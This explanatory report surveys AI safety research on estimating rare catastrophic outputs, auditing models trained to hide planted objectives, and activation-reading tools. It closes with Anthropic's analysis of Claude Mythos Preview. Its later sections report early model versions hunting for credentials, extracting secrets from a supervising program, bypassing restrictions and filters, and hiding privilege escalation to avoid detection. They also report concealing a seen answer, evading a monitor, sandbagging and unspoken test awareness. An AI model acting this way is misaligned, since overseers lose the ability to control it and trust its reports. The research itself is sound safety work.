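The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out this conjecture and the reason for wanting it. Suppose a developer has a second program, a catastrophe detector, that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The developer wants to know how often the detector would go off, and to train the model until the answer is almost never. Random sampling is too slow if catastrophes are rare. (The detector might also make mistakes, which a better estimate of how often it goes off would not correct.)

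Knowing a network's structure could help an analyst estimate the probability of a rare output. In one example, the detector goes off only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the analyst knows from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

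Three million runs would probably be too few. With a million per condition, there is about a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, which would make the estimate zero. A hundred million runs per condition would measure each probability to within about 10%, and the total of 300 million is still far less than 10¹⁸.

Knowing that the conditions are independent matters much more. If one fault in the model causes all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The runs used to measure each condition would be too few to confirm independence, so someone has to establish it by analysing the network, and the example assumes they already have.

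According to the matching sampling principle, such an analysis is always possible in some form. For every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is a short explanation to give it, such that for any tolerance ε the estimator

- takes no more time than about 1/ε² forward passes,
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, and
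- is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from a sample.

A person does not have to understand the explanation, which can be about as long as the list of weights. In circuit tracing, by contrast, researchers label features and read a graph. The estimator only has to match sampling, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

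The principle is plausible because large discrepancies have causes. Suppose a circuit takes 100 yes-or-no inputs, and a simple calculation puts its average output at 0.5 when the true value is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the gap is too large to be a coincidence, some structure must account for it. Perhaps several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, which can be included in the explanation. Or perhaps only ten of the inputs affect the output, and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of them. This argument is not a proof, since some kinds of structure may have no short explanation.

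The explanation could contain the answer, which the estimator would then repeat. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center gives the network a second input, the context, and chooses it at random after fixing the explanation. The estimator must then do well on average over all contexts, and there are too many for the explanation to list the answer for each one.

A harder problem is that "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The researchers illustrate the idea with a network whose average output is 0 according to a simple analysis, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator checks. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, giving 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave the same way. The researchers consider the idea clear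 enough to guide their work, but nobody can prove or refute the general principle until the term is defined precisely.

The principle could also be true but useless, because a short explanation may exist that no one can find. A second version therefore requires an algorithm that tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as it goes, in about the time that training takes. Its accuracy would be an average over random training runs, so the particular network a developer releases could be an exception.

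Wu and colleagues describe the broader conjecture as bold. For example, it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strengths, without having them play. Their results support the conjecture only for wide random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* adds evidence from other random problems. Its methods roughly match or beat sampling at finding the share of space where several random linear conditions all hold, and at counting the solutions of random 3-SAT puzzles. They still lag behind sampling on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of zeros and ones.

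### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have started with much simpler cases of trained networks. One is a network with a very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Cumulant propagation will probably not work even here, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. The researchers instead put the coefficients of a polynomial approximation into the explanation, and believe they can learn these coefficients during training. Computing an average from the coefficients requires summing a very long series, and they have only partly solved that problem.

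The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows that even tiny networks are hard to analyze once fully trained. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. In the task the center's researchers have studied most, the network must give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They tried to estimate the accuracy of three such networks from their weights.

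| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

The smallest network in effect compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. In the regions where mistakes occur, the two multipliers differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. A geometric calculation gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes only a few operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

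This analysis goes through the network's linear regions one by one, and the largest of the three networks has too many regions for that. The researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, approximately tracks the largest number so far. They then used the same idea to design by hand a network with 22 hidden units that reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not explain most of the original network's other 11 units or control the errors in their approximations, so their partial understanding did not produce a competitive estimate.

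Sampling is very easy for this network, and 10,000 runs would measure its accuracy with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center has nevertheless set an open challenge to match sampling on this network with a mechanistic method. It would regard success as a major breakthrough, even though language models are far larger, with billions of weights.

### The 2026 estimation contest

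The researchers also invited outsiders to improve their methods for random networks. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, these methods break down as networks get deeper, but its researchers were confident someone could improve them. Contestants in the challenge, which the center runs with the company AIcrowd, submit a program that takes a network's weights and estimates the average output of each unit within a fixed number of FLOPs. They can use any method, including sampling, although the organisers strongly expected the best methods to avoid it.

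So far the results depend on the shape of the network. In the first phase, which ran in June and July 2026, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed, highly symmetrical set of points and reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. For the second phase, which accepts entries until 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive.

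The change fits the conjecture about depth. The ratio of layers to width was 1/8 in the first phase and is 1/64 in the second. The four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation had done well also had a ratio of 1/64. With third-order cumulants, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times lower at 1/64 than at 1/8.

504aldo, a contestant ranked around tenth in September, has published a detailed account of a cumulant method for the wider networks. *Everything we tried* reports a score, combining error and computation, about 200 times better than that of sampling. The original third-order method would have taken 3.7 times the permitted number of FLOPs, so the contestant had to find a version that used fewer. Tracking only means and covariances gave a mean squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. Adding third-order cumulants reduced this to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ but took about 20 times as much computation.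 A rough estimate of the fourth-order cumulants then halved the error.

These figures are the contestant's own, and Claude wrote all the code under the contestant's direction. The rough fourth-order estimate also relies on constants fitted to eight of the contest's public networks. These constants tend to work for the other networks because all the networks have random weights from the same distribution. Training would change that distribution in ways that depend on the task, and an entry tuned to random networks would have no comparable set of examples to fit its constants to.

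## Models with planted hidden objectives: testing whether the analysis finds them

When the Alignment Research Center estimated a small network's accuracy from its weights, it could measure the estimate's error by running the network thousands of times. An analysis that looks for harmful objectives in a language model has no such check. If it finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model has no harmful objectives or the analysis missed them.

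To test an analysis method, one group of researchers trains a model to pursue a chosen objective and hide it. Auditors who do not know the objective then use the method to look for it. The share of audits in which they fail to find it is the method's false-negative rate, at least for flaws like the planted one.

### The auditing game

Sam Marks and colleagues proposed these contests, which they call auditing games, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that gives whatever answers it expects a reward model to score highly. (A reward model is a network that scores answers during training in place of human judges.)

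Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the training in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model first learned from text that included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to find the shared reason for these behaviors, so noticing chocolate in every recipe is not enough.

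Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench*, a later study of auditing tools (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Four teams are too few to compare techniques, and nobody can play again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with a language model agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent.

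The agents' successes depended on interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning. Agents with a sparse autoencoder could succeed if it had been trained on the same data as the target model, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that they failed if its training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as another way to search for text that revealed the objective. If so, it would be much less useful for a model whose objective did not come from an identifiable set of documents.

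### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Testing a tool on one planted objective cannot show whether it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. One version of the model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

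Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe a fictional AI with the behaviour. Many of these models gave answers that disclosed the behaviour. This happened on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on demonstrations and 51% for models trained on documents.

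They therefore trained the models not to admit to their planted behaviours, again in two ways. The milder method trained the models to imitate evasive answers. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalised admissions and cut the admission rate to 1% or 2%. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

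In the baseline condition, the agent could only chat with the target. Black-box tools gave it other ways to obtain text from the model without examining activations:

- In prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues.
- In user persona sampling, the model writes the next message from the user.
- In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.

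Each of these tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into likely next tokens. The table shows some of the success rates across all 56 models.

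| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

How the researchers trained the target model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and in 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

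White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations with the milder concealment, and lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment. Even the gain on the easiest models may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the models with milder concealment.

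Sparse autoencoders helped most clearly with one of those 12 models, which argues against regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder that showed active features for AI governance and regulation. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded prefilling, and in the same number with scaffolded text completion.

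### Useful evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents given ordinary text completion as a tool never used it in two thirds of their runs. They succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models.

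Other tools misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents spent time investigating these. Agents also sometimes misinterpreted relevant evidence. One model cheats on programming tasks by writing code that produces the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code without checking for cheating.

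Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. But larger models also have trouble choosing where to look. In a new version of the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better when they could search only the early training text than when they could search all the training data. Agents with access to all the data searched mainly the later stages, where they expected a flaw to originate, but the documents about reward models were in the early text.

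### Asking a second model to read activations

A list of features or tokens still leaves the agent to work out what it means. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model under study. They write a question with a placeholder token in front of it, and add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after an early layer:

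h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, the vector added to the oracle's activations is (6, 8). This rescaling lets the oracle read activations of any size.

The oracle then trains on about a million examples of three kinds of task. It answers questions about the assistant's instructions, answers yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no human labels, so any text can supply examples. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

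Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group hints at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three types of secret.

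*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations, so a correct answer does not prove that the oracle found anything beyond the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training models on facts about fictional people, then giving the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Accuracy on questions such as the person's favourite food was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So oracles can recover some information that is only in the weights, but most of their answers on this test were wrong. They also give wrong answers without any sign of uncertainty, because they were not trained to express it.

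### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

A question can itself suggest an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that seems plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder avoids this by writing a description without a question. It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, V, turns an activation h into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor, R, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

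‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Nobody can supply the correct description of an activation, so the method uses reconstruction error as a substitute. This error can be low even when the text is false or unreadable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both networks on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, and penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from that style. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the descriptions did not rely on a hidden code. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

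An intervention gave more direct evidence that the descriptions reflect the model's computation. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

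Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the auditing game again, this time withholding the training data that had planted the objective. Agents with the new tool won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found a description that linked the behaviour to known reward-model biases.

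If each audit has a 13% chance of finding the objective, an auditor would need 22 independent audits for a 95% chance that at least one finds it, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report. The researchers also had help that a real audit would lack, because they read activations from a layer where earlier work on the same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer detected individual biases, but their output never mentioned reward models.

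The method takes far more computation than an activation oracle. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about 5 million tokens.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain a lot of false information. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much, using the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and check them against the text the open model had been processing. They also tested whether a reader who saw only the description could answer questions about features of the text, such as its topic or tense.

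| Model under study | Correct answers from the description | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly wrong and still useful because its errors tend to be on topic. In one example, the text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming up, but the three names it gives are invented.

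Reconstruction training can reward such inventions. An invented name may lead the reconstructor to produce an activation for "a person's real name", which is close to the correct one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction most, followed by deleting false but relevant claims, then false and irrelevant ones. Because true claims helped most, they had expected further training to reduce the inventions. The rate of inventions stayed roughly flat in their Claude models. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. This does not establish that one caused the other, because both changed over the same training runs.

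The reconstruction score can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is one of the first two. The reconstructor must guess one activation of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 or 4, an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so including the information does not improve the verbaliser's score. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, which makes such partial information useful. On three models, this limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness.

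A claim counted as "unsupported" in these tests is unsupported by the text, but it may still be true. For example, a correct description of a rhyme the model is planning would probably count as unsupported, because the rhyme has not appeared yet. Auditors care most about claims of this kind, which they cannot check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on general themes more than specific details, and on claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both kinds of claim were more often true when the researchers could check them, but it is unknown whether the same holds for claims about a model's reasoning.

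### Reading activations compared with questioning the model

On AuditBench, clever prompting worked better than examining the model's internals. The best black-box tools don't need the weights, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window offers, because the auditor has to write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format. An auditor with limited time should probably start with these tools.

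Black-box tools work less well when the auditor is unlikely to try a prompt that exposes the flaw. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained models to deliberately underperform on tests and mixed them with sound models. In a trial round, two of the five models underperformed unless they received a password. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access in that study was not enough to identify the underperforming models. In the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, chatting easily exposed the recipes, but without training data, agents rarely found the reason for them unless they could read the activations.

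White-box methods can also miss information inside a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, into words. An autoencoder made from copies of that model could then miss the trigger.

### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to detect. Training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly interpretable part of its activations, and some simple tools can recover the subject of that training. Several AuditBench successes seem to be of this kind. When the researchers had the model that flatters Anthropic staff write user messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations contained many such users. A harmful objective that developed gradually over ordinary training might leave no such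 trace.

Researchers can make planted flaws less conspicuous by mixing ordinary conversations into the extra training data. Such conversations made up 90% of that data for two of the three types of secret in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, and the oracles still recovered some of the secrets. Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because researchers train the models to hide them, whereas many natural flaws appear openly once someone asks the right question. Anthropic reports that its auditing agents found unplanted behaviours in Claude 4, and descriptions of activations helped show that faulty training data caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English prompts in other languages. Nobody knows how many other flaws the tools missed in either case.

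In the most relevant experiment, from AuditBench, audits succeeded more than twice as often with one way of planting and hiding the behaviour as with another, although the 14 behaviours, the original model and the auditing agent stayed the same. A detection rate therefore depends on the training method as well as the tool, and nobody knows which training method best resembles how a harmful objective would arise in practice. Even a tool that finds most planted flaws may fail on a real one, though a tool that misses most of them is unlikely to be dependable on subtler flaws.

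AuditBench also has no sound models, so it cannot measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's pre-release audit on two sound models and three that had been trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the sound models. The researchers concluded that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. The test provides little evidence about false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

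## Claude Mythos Preview: internal analysis in a release assessment

A developer preparing a release does not know what an audit should find, unlike researchers who plant an objective in a model. Anthropic faced this uncertainty in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. About 30 of the more than 240 pages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describe what the company's researchers found in the model's activations.

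### A restricted release

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to a small number of partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It restricted the release mainly because the model was skilled at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. These were ordinary tests of behaviour, so Anthropic would probably have restricted the release even if nobody had examined the model's activations.

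Internal analysis was more relevant to whether the model was safe to use as an agent, working on computers with little supervision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, the one that came closest to behaving as its developers intended. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people supervise it less closely.

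The company had faced a similar decision in February about whether to let its own staff use an early version. For the first time, it kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks. They found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals, and internal use began on 24 February.

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review. Early versions searched for passwords and access tokens they had not been given, tried to get around restrictions and, in a few cases, hid what they had done. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all in versions from before its most effective corrective training. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model enough in long working sessions, where rare behaviour is most likely to appear.

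A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to such incidents, because models often leave out important information. Mythos Preview may also have learned to write reasoning that scores well, because an error exposed its reasoning to the scoring code in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the danger of the model acting against its developers' intentions, describes this error.

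### Reading and changing the activations

Anthropic had used internal analysis before releasing earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For Mythos Preview, the researchers' three main tools included a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and an activation verbaliser, which was a copy of an earlier version of Mythos Preview that they had trained to describe activations in words.

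The third tool was a set of directions in the model's activations, each representing a concept such as "cautious" or "this is a test". To find a direction v, the researchers compared activations from two sets of texts:

v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it runs is called steering:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative α suppresses it. Suppose the average activation is (2, 5) for prompts that mention a test and (1, 3) for similar prompts that do not. Then v is (1, 2), and steering the activation (4, 4) with α = −1 changes it to (3, 2). If the model's behaviour changes too, the direction has some causal effect. Researchers can steer with a feature from the sparse autoencoder in the same way.

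The verbaliser's descriptions, like those in the previous section, can contain invented details, so Anthropic gives most weight to concepts that recur. The researchers analysed various early versions of the model, so the findings may not describe the version that partners received.

### Flagging unusual training transcripts

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Anthropic's staff could read only a small fraction of these attempts, so they used features to choose which ones to examine:

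1. They listed concepts of concern, including deception, distress and reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.
2. An automated system found the features that corresponded to each concept.
3. For each sampled transcript, the system recorded the highest activation of each feature.
4. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
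5. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed groups with an innocent explanation, such as a story about deception.
6. Researchers read the most concerning transcripts that remained.

The threshold guarantees many false alarms. Each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so with 50 independent features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. Later filtering therefore has to remove many false alarms, and it could also remove a transcript that deserved attention.

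In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer for files explaining how its work would be graded. In another, the model had been told to work in a web browser but found a way to run system commands, and features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it did so.

A third transcript exposed a bug in the training task. The model had to delete some files but had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

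These findings affected decisions, since Anthropic fixed some of the training problems the system found. But it never used the feature activations to score the model. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to avoid detection without changing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

Nobody knows how many problems the feature system missed. Anthropic reports no test of it like the one it ran on a key part of its main training monitor, which reads the transcripts themselves. That part detected about 90% of realistic examples of reward hacking often enough to raise a serious alarm. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the transcripts repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the examples fell below that threshold.

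Reading transcripts also produced the most notable finding from training. A Claude model summarised several hundred thousand of them, and researchers reviewed the results. In about 0.05% of training episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would help it with a task. It succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. The published examples from the feature system do not show how often a behaviour occurred.

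### Activations during rule-breaking

Anthropic also examined the activations in transcripts where it already knew the model had misbehaved. In one, the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

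Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, and the verbaliser's output described an attempt to extract secrets. The researchers concluded that the model represented the actions as risky, but neither tool gave clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback method were also active. The researchers speculate that the drive to complete the task outweighed the risk.

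The two tools' readings were harder to reconcile in a second case. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a script that would run with dangerous permissions. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a version in which the user would add the permissions later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, while the verbaliser described the plan as legitimate. The researchers' explanation is that the model represented the plan as a way around a check but not as wrong. This is plausible, but an analyst can easily fit a story to two different readings, and the researchers did not describe an intervention that would test theirs.

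Internal analysis was most informative about attempts to hide wrongdoing. An early version of the model needed to edit files it lacked permission to edit, so it inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later comparisons of the files clean, which is a reasonable technical explanation. But features for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbaliser described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

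In another transcript, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It then submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened the stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Here the written reasoning already revealed the concealment. The internal analysis also found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident, unless the autoencoder lacked the relevant feature.

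From these readings, Anthropic concluded that the early versions had represented their actions in the incidents as deceptive, even where the text was ambiguous. But ordinary use and monitoring of the model's text had revealed the incidents and provided the estimates of how common they were. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and none involving the final version.

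### Steering to find causes

To find out what makes destructive actions more likely, the researchers collected real sessions in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. They cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. They tried a large set of directions and found three groups with reliable effects:

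| Direction strengthened | Written deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The result for emotions was unexpected. The researchers suspect that the positive directions push the model to act immediately and the negative ones push it to stop and think.

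The same pattern appeared without steering. The directions for positive emotions were more active on average before destructive actions than in similar sessions where the model stopped to deliberate. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent guide to the system card, Anthropic's chart shows this difference growing from about 0.25 to 0.6 standard deviations over the five preceding actions. Even the larger difference would predict destructive actions poorly. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen destructive case would have a higher reading than a randomly chosen deliberative one only about 66% of the time.

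Steering also showed that a feature's label does not determine its effect. In the session where the model hunted for credentials, the researchers reduced the hunting both by suppressing the feature for unsafe and risky code and by strengthening it. The model did the task by ordinary means when they suppressed the feature, and more often declared the task unsafe and refused when they strengthened it. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made misconduct more common, and a larger one led to refusals.

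Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. It notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature are all negative, but this is weak support because the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The steering result is stronger, and it means a developer could not safely remove a fault by switching off every feature with an alarming label.

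The researchers had less success explaining how training had produced the misconduct. They took transcripts in which the finished model had misbehaved, cut them before the misconduct, and compared how the finished model and the original pretrained model continued them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased most during later training, while deception and destructive actions had decreased slightly. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because the effect of a feature often changed during training. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, turning up examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

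After the incidents in internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalise behaviour such as escalating permissions and making changes well beyond the request. This corrective training did not depend on the steering results either. The steering experiments helped explain the misconduct, but nothing in either report suggests that they changed a decision about the model.

### Checking whether the model recognised a test

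A model that detects a test might behave well only during the test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, but they could also represent this without writing it down. Anthropic looked for this unwritten awareness in its automated behavioural audits, in which another model invents situations and tries to provoke misconduct. Anthropic had not applied this check to earlier models.

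The researchers first removed audits in which the instructions mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied the verbaliser to the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each model turn, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. Another language model judged whether the verbaliser's description indicated a test.

In one audit, a simulated credit-union customer asked a routine question and hinted at suicidal thoughts. Mythos Preview answered as if to a real person and gently offered a crisis line's details. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser's output described an AI safety test.

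Overall, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken. For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions inside Anthropic, and only seven (about 0.3%) showed awareness. The verbaliser therefore does not report awareness indiscriminately, though Anthropic warns that it might raise more false alarms in real situations with higher stakes. The comparison does not measure how often the verbaliser misses awareness.

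In its summary, Anthropic gives a much higher figure, saying that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. This figure appears to count separate conversations with at least one such turn. If 7% of turns showed awareness independently of one another, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one. An audit can include several conversations, and most complete audits contained some unspoken awareness, though this may be partly because their closing discussions referred to evaluation more openly.

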